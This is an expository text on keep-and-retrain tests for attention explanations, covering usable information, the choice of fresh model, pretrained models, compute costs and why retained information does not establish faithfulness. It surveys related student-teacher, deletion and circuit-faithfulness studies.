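Every filler has some weakness, so it helps to repeat the test with several. If accuracy is about the same with mask tokens, closed gaps and realistic values, it probably doesn't depend on visible gaps. If accuracy is high only with mask tokens, either the pattern was giving away the label or the other fillers made the task harder. A pattern-only model can help distinguish between these explanations.

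## How the choice of fresh model changes the result

A fresh model's accuracy depends on the kept elements, the kind of model, and the number of training examples. A linear classifier, a small Transformer and a pretrained language model can reach very different accuracies on the same reduced inputs, even though the mutual information between those inputs and the labels is the same for all three. Describing what the test measures therefore requires a second quantity that depends on the model.

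### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define such a quantity. They start from a predictive family V, the set of models that somebody is able to use. Each model f in the family gives every label y a probability f[x](y) when it receives the input x. It can also predict from no input at all, for which they write ∅. The uncertainty that remains for the best model in the family is

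$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[x](y)\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the model's log loss on one example. It is 0 if the model gives the correct label a probability of 1, one bit if it gives ½, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. The symbol "inf" stands for the lowest average loss that models in the family can reach or approach. Usable information is the amount by which the input lowers this loss:

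$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

If the model family V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. *Data Checklist* (2024), a paper on testing datasets, points out that real model families are smaller, so they usually leave some of the mutual information unused.

Mutual information and usable information differ most clearly when text is encrypted. If every film review in a dataset is encrypted with RSA, which is designed to be impossible to reverse in practice without the secret key, the encrypted text still determines the original, so both have the same mutual information with the label. But a text classifier can learn almost nothing from the encrypted reviews, so their usable information is close to zero. Decrypting the reviews makes the information usable again without adding any information about the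 label.

In the exclusive-or task, the label is 1 if exactly one of two elements is 1. The elements together carry one bit of information about the label, but a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score for each element, cannot do better than giving both labels a probability of ½, so the usable information is zero. If the regression also receives the product of the two elements, the usable information rises to one bit.

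Choosing a few words from a text can likewise raise the usable information, as when a snippet classifier outscores a full-text model.

The log loss of a fresh model on test data gives a lower bound on the task information, as accuracy does through Fano's inequality. Suppose half of all reviews are positive, and the model gives the correct labels of four test reviews (a real estimate needs far more) probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.3. The average loss is 0.57 bits, and subtracting it from the label's entropy of 1 bit gives a lower bound of 0.43 bits. The accuracy of 75% would guarantee only 0.19 bits. Log loss can give a higher bound than accuracy because it takes the model's confidence into account, but for the same reason it can give a much lower one, even below zero, if the model is confidently wrong.

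The definition refers to the best model in the family, but training has to find a good one from a limited number of examples. Xu and colleagues prove that an estimate from N examples differs from the true usable information, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, by at most

$$4\,\mathfrak{R}_N+2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

The first term, the Rademacher complexity, measures how well the family can fit pure noise in N examples, and B is a limit on the size of the log-probabilities. Both terms typically halve when the number of examples quadruples, but the guarantee is loose. If no model in the family gives a label a probability below 1%, the second term alone is 0.36 bits for 10,000 examples at 95% confidence. For 1,000 examples it is 1.14 bits, more than the 1 bit a two-class label can carry. The formula is more useful for describing a trade-off. A rich family can use more kinds of pattern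 but is more likely to learn accidental ones, while a very simple family may be unable to represent the relation between input and label.

### The same reduced series in two classifiers

In Schwenke and Atzmueller's time-series study, the result depended heavily on the choice of fresh model. They retrained Transformers on the attention-reduced series and also trained a shapelet classifier on the same series. The classifier measures how closely a new series matches each shapelet, and a random forest of 100 decision trees predicts the class from these measurements.

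The table covers the 38 good runs, in which the symbol-trained Transformer averaged 84.5% accuracy on the full series. Losses are percentage points below that Transformer's accuracy.

| Thresholds and scoring | Points removed | Retrained Transformer | Shapelet classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full series | 0% | 0 | 4.4 |
| 0.50 and 0.33 × highest score, sum | 4% | 4.4 | 6.9 |
| 1.00 and 0.83 × average score, sum | 48% | 7.1 | 23.6 |
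| 1.00 and 0.83 × average score, maximum | 56% | 11.1 | 31.9 |
| 1.25 and 0.67 × average score, maximum | 70% | 10.2 | 35.3 |
| 1.25 and 0.67 × average score, sum | 92% | 26.6 | 52.0 |

The shapelet classifier started 4.4 points behind the Transformer. Even after subtracting this gap, it lost about 31 points in the setting that removed 70% of the series, while the Transformer lost 10. The Transformer's 74% accuracy in that setting shows that attention does not discard most of the task information, but someone who ran the test only with shapelets would have measured about 49% and might have concluded that it does.

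Over all 170 runs, shapelets beat the symbol-trained Transformers on full symbol series by about 9 points, so they are not a weaker method in general. The good runs somewhat favour the Transformer because they were selected by its accuracy.

Schwenke and Atzmueller are not sure why the shapelets did so badly, but suggest that their limit on the search may have been too tight. They also think the form of the remaining information suits a Transformer better. This is plausible because interpolation replaces much of each series with straight lines, which erases the short shapes that the shapelet classifier looks for. When only 4% of the points were missing, the classifier lost just 2.5 points of its own accuracy.

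Another possible explanation, less favourable to claim A, is that part of the Transformer's lead comes from the positions of the kept steps rather than their values. A Transformer receives the position of every step, so it can learn from where the kept steps lie. A shapelet can match anywhere in a series, which makes this pattern hard to exploit. Training a model on the positions alone would help to test this explanation.

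For claim A, one successful model is enough, because each model's accuracy is only a minimum for what the reduced input allows. It therefore makes sense to try several kinds of fresh model, choose the one with the highest validation accuracy and report its test accuracy. The full-input control must then use the same kind of model. Suppose a Transformer scores 64% on full series, and a shapelet classifier scores 79% on full series and 70% on reduced ones. Comparing the 70% with the Transformer's 64% would make the reduction look like an improvement, although it lowered the shapelet classifier's accuracy by 9 points.

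### Pretrained models

Many of the text experiments use BERT or RoBERTa as the fresh model, and some of what these models learned in pretraining is useful. If "luminous" occurs in only two training snippets, a randomly initialized network has little chance to learn that the word is praise, while a pretrained one has probably learned this already. Pretraining therefore lets the fresh model use more of the information in the kept words.

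A pretrained model such as BERT or RoBERTa can also guess missing words, because it was trained to fill in masked ones. The task is harder here because most of the words are masked. Still, if the snippet keeps "a complete waste of", the model can infer that the next word was "time". The guess relies on the kept words, so it does not add to their task information. But it lets many different selections lead to the same reconstructed sentence, which narrows the gap between a good selection and a random one.

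A serious problem arises when the fresh model already knows the answer. If the task is to decide from a passage whether the Nile flows through Egypt, a language model can answer correctly without the passage. It may also have read the test reviews during pretraining, so that a title and an unusual phrase are enough to recall the verdict. The accuracy then reflects knowledge stored in the model's weights and is poor evidence of how much information the kept words contain. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on language models' explanations of their own answers, warns that this makes masking tests unreliable, because a prediction can stay the same when the supposedly important words are removed. The warning concerns tests without retraining, but it also applies to retrained models because fine-tuning does not erase stored knowledge.

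The definition of usable information includes one control, the loss with no input. According to *Data Checklist*, models fine-tuned without frozen weights satisfy the definition of a predictive family, so a tester can fine-tune a second copy on empty inputs and compare the two. This control measures what the model gains from the balance of the labels alone. It does not detect knowledge about the Nile, because an empty input contains no question about the Nile.

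For tasks with a question Q, the better comparison is with a copy that receives only the question. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the corresponding quantity, the usable information that one variable provides beyond another:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X_S\to Y\mid Q)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Q)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Q,X_S)$$

Suppose the two answers are equally common, and the log loss is 0.60 bits with the question alone and 0.35 bits with the kept words added. The kept words then contribute 0.25 bits. If the baseline were empty inputs, which give a loss of 1 bit, their contribution would appear to be 0.65 bits.

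Training the same pretrained model on random selections of the same size is another useful control. Both models have the same stored knowledge and ability to fill gaps, so any advantage from the attended words must come from the selection. If random words give 90% and attended words 92%, claim A may well hold, but selecting words by attention adds little. Training a copy of the network from random weights shows how much the result depends on pretraining, although the copy may do badly simply because the dataset is small. Testing on texts written after the pretraining data were collected rules out recall of those particular texts.

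### The number of training runs

Controls multiply the number of training runs, because each selection rule needs a fresh model for every selection size and random seed. The invented film-review experiment compared four rules at four sizes, with five models each, which takes 80 runs. The full-input control adds 5 runs, and the pattern-only models for the attended words add 20, five at each size. If one run takes 20 minutes, all 105 take 35 hours on a single processor. With a model that takes a hundred times as long to train, they take almost five months.

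Madsen and colleagues could run their recursive removal test because one of their networks was small and the other, RoBERTa, only needed fine-tuning. In 2021 they expected difficulties with larger language models such as T5. They also exclude scoring methods like SHAP, whose computation grows exponentially with the number of elements. Attention doesn't have this problem, but the rounds of the recursive procedure must run one after another because each one uses the model from the round before.

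A related experiment in *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to check estimates of how much each training example influences a language model. It dropped training examples instead of input elements. For each of 50 random seeds, it trained one model on all the data and 50 models that each lacked one example. This was feasible because the model was GPT-2 small, from 2019, and each run made three passes over only about 1,000 text sequences.

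A single model trained on randomly reduced inputs avoids most of these runs. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* reports that this training did not lower RoBERTa's performance on unreduced inputs across 16 datasets. Testing another selection then takes only one pass through the model, so a program can search many selections for the one with the best score.

### Fine-tuning the original model

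Cai and colleagues compared full retraining with two procedures that take less compute. Both start from the original model's weights. Keep-and-fine-tune updates all layers on a fifth of the training images, and the version that takes the least compute updates only the last layer, the classification head, on a tenth of them.

The reported hundredfold speed-up assumes a tenth of the data and a tenth of the epochs, or passes through the data. The actual saving depends on how long full training takes. In the experiments, head-only training always lasted 10 epochs, while full training lasted 30 on handwritten digits, 80 on CIFAR10 and 300 on STL10. With a tenth of the data, head-only training therefore processes 30, 80 and 300 times fewer images than full training. Fine-tuning the whole network for 30 epochs on a fifth of the data processes about 5, 13 and 50 times fewer.

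The table shows test accuracy in percent when 10% of the pixels remain.

| Dataset and training | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, full retraining | 78.6 | 94.4 | 97.3 | 99.0 |
| Digits, fine-tuning | 56.0 | 87.6 | 94.8 | 99.0 |
| Digits, head only | 32.9 | 59.2 | 74.2 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR10, full retraining | 63.3 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 83.9 |
| CIFAR10, fine-tuning | 42.2 | 46.4 | 62.5 | 70.0 |
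| CIFAR10, head only | 19.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 31.6 |

The methods rank the same in every row, which supports using the versions that take less compute to choose between methods. But the accuracies differ widely between rows, and so do the amounts of task information they guarantee.

If the original model's layers are frozen and only a new head is trained, the network still processes fragments with features it learned from intact images, so much of the distribution shift remains. It also cannot learn to use anything those features ignore. Suppose a review classifier relies on "two stars" and its features barely reflect the word "dull". The word "dull" alone would be enough to show that the review is negative, but a new head on the old layers could not use it. The low score would then result from the original model's features rather than from a lack of task information in the text that was kept.

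Cai and colleagues consider this closeness to the original model an advantage because they want to evaluate explanations of that model. But it can be misleading for claim A. On CIFAR10, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients are practically tied after full retraining, but almost 8 points apart when only the head changes. The full-retraining result is a better indication of how much task information the two selections hold.

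Starting from the original weights can also help the new model, because the original model learned the task from complete inputs, including elements that the selection rule drops. For example, a fine-tuned review classifier may have learned to treat "two stars" as negative, even if the reduced training texts rarely contain those words. High accuracy on new reduced inputs still shows that they contain the needed information, but it doesn't show that a model could have learned the task from reduced inputs alone.

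On ImageNet, Cai and colleagues trained only the heads of pretrained networks, so the evidence that versions that need less compute rank methods in the same order as full retraining comes from three small image datasets. That evidence covers three gradient-based methods and does not include attention weights.

### Large language models

Few researchers seem to have applied keep-and-retrain to large language models, even in 2025 and 2026. Recent work on these models tends to change the input and query the same model again. For example, in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo (2026) asks a model for an answer and an explanation, removes from the input the concepts that the explanation does not credit, and asks again. This made the explanations more faithful by two measures, on two datasets and with several families of models.

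Like keep-and-retrain, the method requires the second answer to come from the credited concepts or from what the model already knows. But without a fresh model and correct labels, it does not measure how much task information those concepts hold.

Access to attention weights is also an obstacle, because companies that offer models only through an online service generally do not reveal them. For a model with open weights, the test could take much less compute than retraining the model. Claim A is about the data, so the fresh model need not be as large as the original. A tester could run the large model once over a labelled dataset, extract the most attended words and train a BERT-sized classifier on them. If the classifier did well, that would be good evidence for claim A, but if it failed, the words might still contain enough information for a model with the large model's knowledge and skill.

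## Why retained information is not yet faithfulness

A successful keep-and-retrain experiment invites the following argument:

1. The original model gave certain elements the most attention.
2. A fresh model can solve the task from those elements alone.
3. The original model therefore relied on those elements.

The elements a Transformer attends to can contain enough information to solve the task even if the model didn't rely on them, because a heavily attended element may contribute little to the output. For example, in a copy task where two elements each contain the answer, a newly trained model succeeds with either one, regardless of which the original model used.

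### The missing premise

The argument needs a further premise, that the rest of the input could not have produced the original model's accuracy. Let *a* be that accuracy, and let *r* be the best accuracy anyone could reach from the dropped elements and their positions. Let *d* be the share of inputs in which changing the kept elements can change the original model's output. Then

$$d\ge a-r$$

If we overwrite the kept elements of every input with the same filler, the output can change in at most a share *d* of the inputs, so the original model still gets at least *a* − *d* right. Only the dropped elements now give it information about the input, so it can't get more than *r* right. Therefore *a* − *d* is at most *r*.

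If accuracy is 92% and *r* is 60%, the kept elements must matter in at least 32% of inputs. The invented film-review experiment gives a much weaker result. A fresh model still reached 84% accuracy there without the most attended half of the words, so the inequality can't guarantee reliance on those words in more than 8% of reviews. The guaranteed share may be even lower, because a fresh model's accuracy can be lower than the best possible *r*.

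The inequality includes neither the attention weights nor the keep-and-retrain result. The removal result and the original model's accuracy support claim B, and a perfect keep-and-retrain score would add nothing to that support.

### True to the model or true to the data

Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels to test faithfulness, because an explanation should account for a model's wrong outputs as well as its right ones, but keep-and-retrain uses correct labels. Suppose a model classifies a positive review as negative because the review contains the phrase "a disaster for its rivals". A faithful explanation would pick out "disaster", but the fresh model would then receive "disaster" with the label "positive". A selection that shows why the original model makes mistakes can therefore lower the score.

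They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. In their hypothetical example, a heatmap highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more convincing, so they trust the model at the right times and perform better, even though the heatmap never reflects how the model reached its output. A fresh model also uses the explanation, so the same objection applies to its success.

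*True to the Model or True to the Data?* demonstrates the difference with Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. The "observational" version infers unknown features from the known ones, so correlated features share the credit. The "interventional" version breaks these correlations. In one experiment on health survey data from 25,535 people, a linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict whether a person would die within five years. Body mass index was not an input, and its interventional value was zero, but its observational value was not, because body mass index correlates with features the model did use.

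Each version did better at a different task. For loan applicants, changing the features that the interventional values ranked highest lowered the model's predicted risk of default far more than changing those that the observational values ranked highest. The biological discovery experiment used real gene measurements and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and ranking genes by the observational values identified more of those 40.

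Keep-and-retrain measures what is in the data, since it can also credit information the original model never used. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) makes a similar distinction. It treats retraining on subsets of features as a way to measure their importance across the training data, which is a different problem from explaining one prediction.

### Pixels that are informative but meaningless to people

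Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) report an extreme case of retained information in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They started with convolutional networks trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In each photograph, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its predicted class, until only 5% of the pixels, about 50, remained. They then trained new networks on these reduced images.

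| Network and input (ResNet20) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original network, full images | 92.5% |
| Original network, selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Fresh network, selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Fresh network, random 5% of pixels | 50.3% |
| Original network, random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |

Four people who tried to classify such remnants averaged 19.2% accuracy, compared with about 94% for people who see whole images. On ImageNet, a newly trained network reached 71.4% accuracy with a tenth of the pixels, about six points below a network given the full photographs. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a class in regions that mean nothing to people. They conclude that the benchmarks contain statistical patterns that also hold in the test images.

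That conclusion may be partly wrong. The selection depended on the class that the original network predicted, so the choice of pixels could itself encode the prediction. A new network that learned this code would reach about the original's accuracy, as these networks did. The comparison with random pixels can't rule this out, because a random choice doesn't encode the prediction. Either way, a network can use information that doesn't look plausible to people.

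The same experiments show that a network need not rely on the information its input retains. One ResNet18 network classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained on the same full images from different starting weights, reached only 25.8% on those remnants, and a VGG16 network reached 27.5%. Yet new networks of a different type learned well from such remnants in all six combinations that Carter and colleagues tried. The ResNet18 pixels would therefore pass a retraining test as an explanation of the VGG16 network, even though that network classifies most of the remnants incorrectly.

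Pixels that are sufficient for a network on their own may not be the ones it relies on when it receives the whole image. When Carter and colleagues used a faster search method on CIFAR-10 images, they found different sufficient pixels, with more of them near the edges. Both sets keep the network confident, so sufficiency alone can't identify which pixels the network relies on for its output on the full image.

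### What agreement adds

If a fresh model trained on the kept elements gives the same outputs as the original, including the wrong ones, this seems to be better evidence for claim B than accuracy alone. But accurate models agree on most inputs anyway. For example, if two binary classifiers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of inputs and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%.

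For two such classifiers, agreement can't fall below 80%, and everything above that comes from shared errors:

| Agreement | Share of the original's errors that the fresh model repeats |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0% |
| 82% | 10% (independent errors) |
| 90% | 50% |
| 94% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% |

Reporting the share of repeated errors directly is more informative. For example, the agreement figures of 62% to 88% in the time-series study are hard to interpret without it. However, measuring this share requires a large test set, because a model with about 90% accuracy makes only about 100 errors on 1,000 inputs.

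Two models can make the same errors for reasons unrelated to the kept elements. Some inputs are hard for every model, and others are mislabeled, so two models that classify them correctly are both marked wrong. A good control is a second model trained on full inputs with a different random seed. If the model trained on the kept elements repeats 70% of the original's errors and the control repeats 65%, the kept elements explain little of the similarity. A large gap would be better evidence, but the choice of which elements to keep could still produce it by encoding the original's prediction.

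Even perfect agreement between two models' predictions does not show that they reason the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg note, without defending it, that many faithfulness tests assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This assumption is false on inputs with copied elements, because one model can use the first copy and another the second, yet always make the same predictions.

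### Students that learn from the original model

A simple change to keep-and-retrain is to train the fresh model on the original model's outputs instead of the correct labels. This follows Jacovi and Goldberg's advice about labels and measures how well the kept elements predict what the original model will do. But redundancy remains a problem, and encoding becomes a more serious one, because the model that selects the elements also produces the outputs the fresh model has to predict.

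Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, avoid the encoding problem by withholding the explanations at test time. They train a student model to imitate a teacher, the model under study. In training, the student receives each full text, the teacher's output and an explanation that marks the 10% of words some method ranks highest. At test time it receives only the text, and the explanations are scored by how well the student agrees with the teacher. *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) states the assumption behind this design, that a student trained with good explanations should simulate the teacher better than one trained with bad explanations or none.

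The teacher was a BERT model that classified 93.5% of IMDb film reviews correctly. BERT students learned from the marked words by aligning their attention with them. A BiLSTM student, which has no attention, predicted the marked words as a second task.

| Words marked during training | BERT student, 1,000 reviews | BERT student, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM student, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
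| Random | 90.6% | 92.4% | 86.4% |
| Positions that encode the output | 82.8% | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 93.6% | 87.3% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 95.2% | 88.3% |

The third row uses a code in which the first tenth of the text marks a positive output and the next tenth a negative one. This code would get a perfect score in a test that supplied explanations to the student, but here it did not significantly help any of these students and clearly harmed the BERT student. Attention ranked first in all three columns, and its lead with the BiLSTM suggests that its advantage doesn't depend only on students that use attention themselves.

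These results favour attention as a teaching aid, but they don't settle claim B. The teacher's output is usually the correct label, so anything that helps a student learn the task also helps it imitate the teacher. When people supplied both the labels and the markings, the markings raised a BERT student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5% with 600 training reviews. A marking could therefore raise a student's agreement with the teacher by pointing to good evidence, whether or not the teacher used it.

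Pruthi and colleagues recognised this problem when they repeated the test with 30 human students. They chose reviews so that the teacher had misclassified half of them, which meant that people could not succeed just by judging the sentiment. Participants who had studied random markings scored 75%, compared with 69% for attention and 68% for LIME, another explanation method. None of the differences was statistically significant.

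The result may also depend on how the student uses the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) compared student training with a test in which a judge sees the explanation while predicting a model's answers. For explanations that list important words in template sentences, scores from the two tests were weakly or negatively correlated.

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) used a student-teacher test on translation Transformers in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. For each sentence, they computed an attribution map of how much each source token contributed to each token of the translation, then fed this map into the attention scores of an untrained student. In one set of experiments, the student had to reproduce the teacher's own translations. They scored the match with BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on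 a scale from 0 to 100.

Without a map, the student scored 54.6 when translating from German to English. With the teacher's attention map, it scored 75.4. The best maps raised the score from 53.4 to 83.0 for French to English and from 59.5 to 82.8 for Arabic to English. Overall, the two best of the eight methods were attention and value zeroing, which measures how much one token's vector changes when the content it receives from another token is blanked.

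Unlike Pruthi and colleagues, Nourbakhsh and colleagues also supplied the map at test time. They computed it from the finished translation, so the student received information about the text it had to produce. They call this an oracle setting and use the scores only to compare methods, but leakage can also affect that comparison because some maps may reveal more about the translation than others. The maps helped when they were supplied to the part of the student that processes the source sentence. Nourbakhsh and colleagues suggest that this gave the student access to future information.

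As a control, they replaced the maps with random ones, which lowered BLEU by two to three points when the target was a human translation. This shows that the maps' content matters, but it doesn't test for leakage, because a random map contains no information to leak. They also found that the most useful maps were those whose top three source tokens another Transformer could best learn to predict. Attention may therefore rank high partly because its maps are easy for a Transformer to use.

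### Tests on the original model

Claim B is about one trained network, so a direct test has to change something and observe that network's output. The simplest change is to delete elements. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful ranking as one for which deleting the top elements quickly makes the model's response less likely. Its method, applied to models that answer questions about images, follows contributions through all the intermediate words of the model's reasoning. In one example, the officer's cap that supported the answer ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct contributions and 2nd when the method included all indirect paths.

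On one benchmark, deleting patches in the order given by the proposed method left an average response score of 0.352, compared with 0.439 for attention rollout (lower is better). This is evidence about the model itself, which keep-and-retrain can't provide. However, the model's output may change because the gaps are unfamiliar as well as because evidence is missing.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replace important words with others that keep the text natural. They mask the 10% of words that an attribution method ranks highest and have a second language model fill the gaps to change the original model's output. If the output doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to half of the text. The best ranking is the one that needs the fewest masked words to change the output.

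An altered text counted as unnatural if the original model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of unaltered sentences. For an instruction-tuned version of Gemma, a small language model, 93% to 99% of texts with mask tokens were unnatural by this measure, but only 1% to 11% of edited texts were. For a version fine-tuned on the task, hardly any altered texts were unnatural, however the gaps were filled. Whether an editor is needed therefore depends on the model.

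On SST sentences, the fine-tuned model changed its output after 33.5% masking on average when the ranking was by gradient size, and after 44.6% when it was random. With integrated gradients, the average was 45.7%, no better than random. On news topics, every method was within about two points of random. These figures are for one of the three editors, and the comparison did not include attention.

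The test has a weakness because an editor can add new evidence. In "a truly superb cast", it can replace "truly" with "hardly" and reverse the model's prediction, even if the model had ignored "truly". The edit shows that a word in that position can change the prediction, but not that "truly" contributed to the original prediction.

Another remedy is to fine-tune the model on randomly masked texts, so that the masked inputs in a test resemble its training data. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* recommends this because models like BERT usually train with only 12% or 15% of words masked, while deletion tests mask anywhere from none to all of them. Ordinary fine-tuning can also make the model worse at handling mask tokens. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning to reduce distribution shift, and reports that it assesses explanations better than earlier metrics on several types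 of data.

Both approaches study a model that has had extra training, which can change what the model relies on. For example, a review classifier that used only the star rating may learn from masked texts to use the adjectives when the rating is missing. Masking the rating then reduces its performance less than it would have before the extra training. This is not a problem if people will use the specially trained model, but results from that model are only indirect evidence about a model already in use.

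Researchers can also intervene inside the network by switching off an attention head, setting its output either to zero or to its average over a dataset. Using the average keeps the network closer to normal operation. Kadem and Zheng report that in experiments by Michel and colleagues, the heads with the largest average attention weights were not necessarily the most important for the task. This is causal evidence against reading importance directly from attention. But redundancy complicates these tests too, because another head may do the same job as the one switched off.

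Some studies test a whole circuit, a set of components thought to perform one task. A well-known circuit in GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Studies usually measure how much higher the network scores "Mary" than "John", first with all its components intact and then with only the circuit intact. If the gap is 4 in the full network and 3 with only the circuit, the circuit recovers 75% of the gap.

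In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices researchers make when measuring a circuit's faithfulness score, including which components to disable and what to replace them with. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared made the same six choices. They found that seemingly insignificant changes to the method can alter the score substantially, so the score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

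One reason is that different replacements remove different information. Replacing a component's output with its average over similar sentences removes what varies between them, such as the names, but keeps what they share, such as the grammar. A circuit that omits the components that process grammar can therefore score well on this test, but do worse when the omitted components are set to zero. Miller and colleagues recommend being clearer about the claim a circuit is supposed to support.

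These tests are directly relevant to claim B, but each measures one kind of dependence under one kind of change. Agreement between several tests is stronger evidence than a high score on one.

### When retained information is enough

Somebody who wants to learn about the task or shorten the data may not need claim B. For example, Schwenke and Atzmueller's reduced time series can be useful because they are easier to read and still let a classifier identify the class. The designer of a sensor that can store only a tenth of its measurements needs to know whether that tenth is enough, not whether an earlier Transformer relied on it. In Song and colleagues' example, the scores rank the informative element first for every model, which would be a serious flaw in an explanation of one model but an advantage for these purposes.

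Retraining can also help audit a dataset. If a classifier can recognise objects from pixels that mean nothing to people, the benchmark may reward something other than recognising objects. Carter and colleagues' experiments are a good reason to investigate this, even if part of the accuracy comes from encoding. Such an audit doesn't require every network to use the same pixels.

In scientific discovery, keep-and-retrain can usefully show that a set of genes contains enough information to predict a drug response. But the set may leave out other genes that predict it equally well, and it may include genes that merely vary together with those that cause the response. Researchers then need experiments on the genes themselves to find the cause.
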